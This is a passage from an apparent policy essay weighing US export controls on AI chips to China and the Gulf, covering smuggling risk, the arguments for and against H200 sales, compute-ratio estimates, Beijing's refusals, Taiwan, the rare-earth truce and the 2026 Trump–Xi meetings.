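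Physical smuggling is probably a smaller risk at a large campus that American companies help run than among small resellers, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. But the UAE is a major shipping hub. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a trade discrepancy that shows how much hardware could go missing in another hub. BIS now requires licenses for local companies in Malaysia but not for G42.

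The deals could also give the Gulf governments their own frontier AI capability, even if no chip or model reaches China. The UAE's armed forces can import advanced chips without a license or a quantity limit. American developers also have more freedom to store their best models in the region now that the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is gone. Whether that is a danger depends on how much Washington trusts these governments, now and over the several years the chips will last.

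The United States can stop future shipments, but it cannot easily recover chips already in the Gulf. It also depends on the Gulf, because American AI companies want Gulf money and electricity and the US military wants help against Iran. The more American companies rely on Abu Dhabi, the more the United States would lose by cutting off chip supplies. War is another risk, and in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

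## The arguments for withholding chips and for selling them

Most American supporters of chip sales to China share their opponents' goal of a lasting American lead in AI, but they disagree about what the sales would do. Opponents expect the sales to help Chinese developers catch up faster, while supporters expect those developers to become dependent on American suppliers and buy less from Huawei.

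### The case for withholding chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Chris McGuire made a similar case in December 2025. Their argument has four premises.

1. AI will soon shape the balance of military and economic power.

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He thought that if both the US and China had it, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and might pull ahead in everything. He added that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

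Chip controls cannot distinguish civilian from military users, because a hospital in Wuhan needs the same license as a weapons laboratory. Armed forces also don't need many chips. A few thousand would run models for planning or targeting, and China has that many regardless of US policy. The premise supports broad controls only if power depends on the general level of a country's science and industry. Amodei has this in mind, but that level also depends on how widely companies use AI, and they can use it widely with models that are a few months old.

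2. The American lead depends on computing power.

McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the one clear American advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that this advantage compounds, because more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more money for research.

Critics can answer that American companies would lead anyway because they spend more. In late 2025 they were investing seven times as much in data centers as their Chinese competitors. McGuire blames the difference on the shortage of chips, which is probably part of the reason, though Chinese AI companies also have less revenue to invest.

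3. A short lead can become a lasting one.

Amodei thinks a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. He says that if China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful systems.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, though not in one place. Chinese models have also stayed within 14 months of the best American ones since 2023, so the American lead has not yet become a lasting one. Amodei's most important premise therefore remains a forecast, though this evidence does not refute it, because he was writing about AI more powerful than the models of those years.

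4. The controls can keep China short of chips at an acceptable cost.

Amodei wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips comes to about $12 billion over several years at the prices in the Supermicro case, so he was probably too optimistic about enforcement. He had better grounds for doubting that China's own chips would soon make up the difference.

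The cost to Nvidia has been small compared with its other sales. Chinese retaliation is a more serious problem, and neither Amodei nor McGuire says much about it. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports threatened American carmakers and arms manufacturers as well as chip companies.

### The case for selling older chips

Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, summarized the case for selling chips to China to investors in May 2025: "The question is not whether China will have AI. It already does." He said the issue was whether the Chinese market would run on American platforms. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick made related arguments for the administration. Taken together, these arguments also rely on four premises.

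1. Sales keep Chinese developers on American software.

Just Security explains that developers build on the large code libraries in Nvidia's CUDA software and become expert in using it, so switching to another company's chips becomes expensive. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply, and each cutoff gives Chinese buyers more reason to find another supplier. The H20 ban of April 2025 had already given them one such reason. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Chinese developers also kept using CUDA without new licensed sales, because they had older, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. Licensed H200 sales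 would increase their reliance on CUDA but are not needed to sustain it.

2. Sales take customers away from Huawei.

The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China* quotes Sacks as saying that Huawei would like "all American chips to be banned in China" so that it could dominate its home market and then the world's.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so imported chips add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing can also reserve customers for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

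Sacks's argument is stronger on the quality of Huawei's products than on the number it sells. Developers such as DeepSeek help Huawei find faults in its software, and they would help less if they could buy all the H200s they wanted. The institute thinks it is too late to prevent this help, because Chinese AI companies will support Huawei's software voluntarily or under pressure.

3. Sales pay for American research.

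Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, or 2.1 percent of its $115.8 billion total revenue. Its quarterly revenue had grown by about $59 billion in a year, more than 24 times the revenue from those sales. Asianet Newsable's *White House AI Czar Sounds Alarm on Nvidia as China Rejects H200* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence had expected the H200 to bring in $10 billion a year from China. That would also be about 2 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its current rate of sales.

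Huang valued the whole Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue. But chip factories could not meet demand in 2026, so most Chinese orders would have displaced orders from other customers. The research argument was much stronger before the 2022 controls, when China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia may be losing interest in the debate. Its new chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

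4. An older chip gives China little help in catching up.

Sacks said of the proposed sales, "I wouldn't give them the latest and greatest." Lutnick had earlier called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Nvidia advertises its Blackwell systems as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, which makes the H200 look harmless.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) takes that figure apart. A factor of 2 comes from running the Blackwells with 4-bit numbers, which few companies could yet exploit fully. Another 3.5 comes from comparing well-connected Blackwells with poorly connected H200s, and 2.5 from ignoring the H200's lower price. What remains is

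30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7.

The 3.5 figure is based on the assumption that Chinese engineers could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia currently sells. If they could not, Blackwells would give 2.5 to 5 times as much inference per dollar as H200s on typical large models. For training, the institute estimates that a Chinese company could match an American cluster by spending about 50 percent more on H200s.

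This is a good answer to the claim that the H200 is obsolete, but it weakens each year as developers make better use of 4-bit arithmetic and move on to Rubin. It also means that the number of chips sold matters more than their age. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* takes a middle position on these grounds. It supports the January rule's attempt to limit volume but argues that the limit is too loose. It also objects that the quality of the chips on offer depends on American progress rather than on what China can already make.

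### How sales would change the compute ratio

The Institute for Progress estimated how selling chips to China would change the ratio of American to Chinese companies' new computing power in 2026. Its first scenarios, from October 2025, covered the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at about half the price. President Trump later declined to approve the chip.

The institute assumed that American chipmakers would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and that American companies would get three-quarters of those not sold to China. Chinese chipmakers would produce the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the ratio would be

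6,890,000 × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31.

The other results depend on how many chips China buys or smuggles and on whether chipmakers can expand production to supply it:

| American chips that reach China | Ratio if production expands | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips equal to 4% of planned US output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
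| 45% of all US chipmakers' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the last case, China would get slightly more new compute than the United States. The 26 percent figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The 45 percent figure is based on the assumption that China would stockpile chips as it did chipmaking machines in 2024.

The institute's December report on the H200 uses the same method but accounts for the chip's higher cost and some continued smuggling. It finds that unlimited H200 sales would reduce the American advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 times on 8-bit arithmetic, or to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies could make full use of the Blackwells' 4-bit arithmetic.

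The estimate for a world without exports has held up fairly well. Epoch AI later put 2026 production at 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and about 1.1 million for all of China. If Nvidia accounts for 63 percent of American output, as the institute assumes, the ratio is

23 ÷ 0.63 × 0.75 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 25.

The sales scenarios were much further from what happened. One can put the actual H200 sales into the institute's October model by counting 3.8 H200s as one B300 and keeping its assumptions about smuggling and expandable production. The last column of this table converts China's extra compute into months of lag, assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year:

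| H200s sold to China in 2026 | US–China ratio | Reduction in China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | None |
| 80,000 (upper estimate of sales to late October) | 11.1 | 6 days |
| 850,000 (CNAS's estimate of the cap) | 7.7 | 1.8 months |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 4.2 | 4.5 months |

The true reductions would probably be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the chips China had before 2026 and those it rents abroad. Even so, the table shows why both sides could feel strongly about a decision that has so far had little effect. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four companies split those chips, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025. Actual sales were less than 3 percent of the three million.

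### What Beijing's refusal shows

Sacks had doubts about his own strategy within four days of Trump announcing the H200 sales. "They're rejecting our chips," he said on December 12, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought China had worked out what the United States was trying to do.

On this reading, Beijing refuses American chips because it agrees with Sacks that they would take customers from Huawei. It had already refused the H20. After Washington allowed sales again in August 2025, Beijing told companies in September not to buy Nvidia's products, as ITIF notes. The refusal would then be evidence that sales hurt Huawei, but also that the policy of selling cannot work, since it requires Beijing to let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips.

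McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. He reasons that China was so short of compute that any American chip would have helped. The Institute for Progress likewise expected Chinese restrictions to be short-lived or limited, and Chinese companies to have strong incentives to buy large numbers of H200s.

The events of 2026 fit Sacks's reading better. Washington offered the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20, and Beijing still kept most of them out. Beijing may now have been holding out for Blackwells, but it seems unlikely to have kept up a bluff through a year of costly shortages. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 on China's wish to build its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

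McGuire was still right that Chinese companies want the chips, since H200 servers sell for high prices on the mainland. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China in which one camp wants to buy the best foreign chips to speed up AI development. Beijing lets that camp import little more than what Huawei cannot supply.

Beijing's control over chip imports weakens the dependence argument, because it lets Beijing decide how dependent its companies become. It also complicates the case against sales, because opponents' worst fears did not come true. *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, a critical LessWrong post from December 2025, argued that the decision would do little harm or good if China refused the chips. But that protection depends on Beijing's import policy, which Beijing can change at any time.

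### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Some people support the controls because they fear advanced AI no matter who builds it. A comfortable lead gives a developer time to stop and test a dangerous system, which it may not dare to do with a rival close behind. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei suggested that democracies could "spend" part of their lead on learning how their models work before building much more powerful ones.

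For this to happen, American companies would have to slow down together. OpenAI cannot safely use up a lead over DeepSeek if Anthropic and Google are only weeks behind, and export controls do not widen the gaps between American companies. The time available may also be short. If the controls have cut China's compute to between a half and a third of what it would have been, they have added about three to five months to the lag, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The US government also does not seem inclined to use up the lead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep it as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

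More modestly, a delay could still give governments and companies a few more months to prepare for dangerous Chinese models. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, and nobody can take back a published model if it turns out to help criminals or terrorists. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that DeepSeek's model was the worst his company had tested at withholding information about biological weapons, although he did not think it was dangerous yet.

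Critics worry that the controls intensify the race. Chinese leaders can see from them that Washington treats AI as a contest it intends to win, which gives Beijing a reason to spend more and to distrust proposals for joint restraint. American companies can then cite China's efforts to argue against regulation at home. But the race would continue without the controls, because both countries want the economic and military benefits of AI. More chips would also put more Chinese developers near the frontier.

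The danger grows if one country seems close to a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would probably sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They would expect a rival to act against the lasting lead Amodei hopes for. Yet they favor strict controls on AI chips, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states, so one can take the danger seriously without wanting to sell chips freely.

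### Taiwan

The controls may also affect the risk of a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that China has more reason to leave TSMC unharmed if Chinese companies depend on it. He favored letting those companies use TSMC's factories while tightening controls on chipmaking machines.

This argument has some logic. China now makes perhaps 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Nvidia would lose most of its production and Huawei would lose very little, so China's relative position would improve greatly. That could matter more to China's leaders as AI becomes more important.

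But a war would also damage China's trade, kill Chinese citizens and possibly bring down the government, and Chinese companies still buy less-advanced chips from TSMC. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry, and no public evidence shows that the chip controls have changed its plans for the island. The United States can reduce its own exposure without selling chips to China by making more of them at home, and TSMC has begun to produce Blackwells in Arizona.

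### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

In 2025, China found a strong response to American controls in restricting exports of rare earths. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. On April 4, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, Beijing began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran out of magnets.

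American officials then treated chips as part of the bargain. When the government agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Lutnick said it had put the chip into the trade deal with the magnets. Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". Later that year, Sacks said that as long as the United States needed some things from China, it would "have to reciprocate in some way".

The dispute escalated again in the autumn. On September 29, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On October 9, China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which covered some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and on October 30 he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce.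 China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule and lowered some tariffs.

The episode supports two opposite conclusions. One is that chips are useful in negotiations, because offering them helped the United States get magnet shipments resumed. The other is that the bargain rewarded retaliation. If Washington says a control protects national security and then trades it for magnets, Beijing has reason to think it can win the next concession the same way. The exchange is also uneven, because China can stop issuing rare-earth licenses at any time, while the United States cannot take back chips it has sold.

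Beijing officially says that the controls abuse the idea of national security to hold back China's development. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named a shortage of chips among the obstacles. Yet China has refused most H200s, perhaps because it would rather make its own chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would help Huawei do so. If that is what Beijing values most, offering finished Nvidia chips gives the United States little bargaining power.

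### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. Their talks in Beijing in May led to no signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

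They repeated those positions in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, but also said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence but did not try to define it.

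Bessent was more specific, saying the two sides had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it could check the other's compliance.

These talks are weak evidence that chip controls make cooperation impossible. BIS issued its rule on remote access the day Trump left for Asia (Tang, 2026, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), and he still met Xi three days later. But the agreements are so thin that distrust may well have limited them.

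By November, Trump and Xi had a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country and had extended the trade truce to January 10, 2027, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against licensing any chip better than the H200.

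Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would probably have to decide what happens to the truce. By then Trump might have less to offer. The defense bill before Congress would bar licenses for Blackwell-class chips, the ones most useful to Chinese developers, for at least 18 months, whatever Beijing promised in return.
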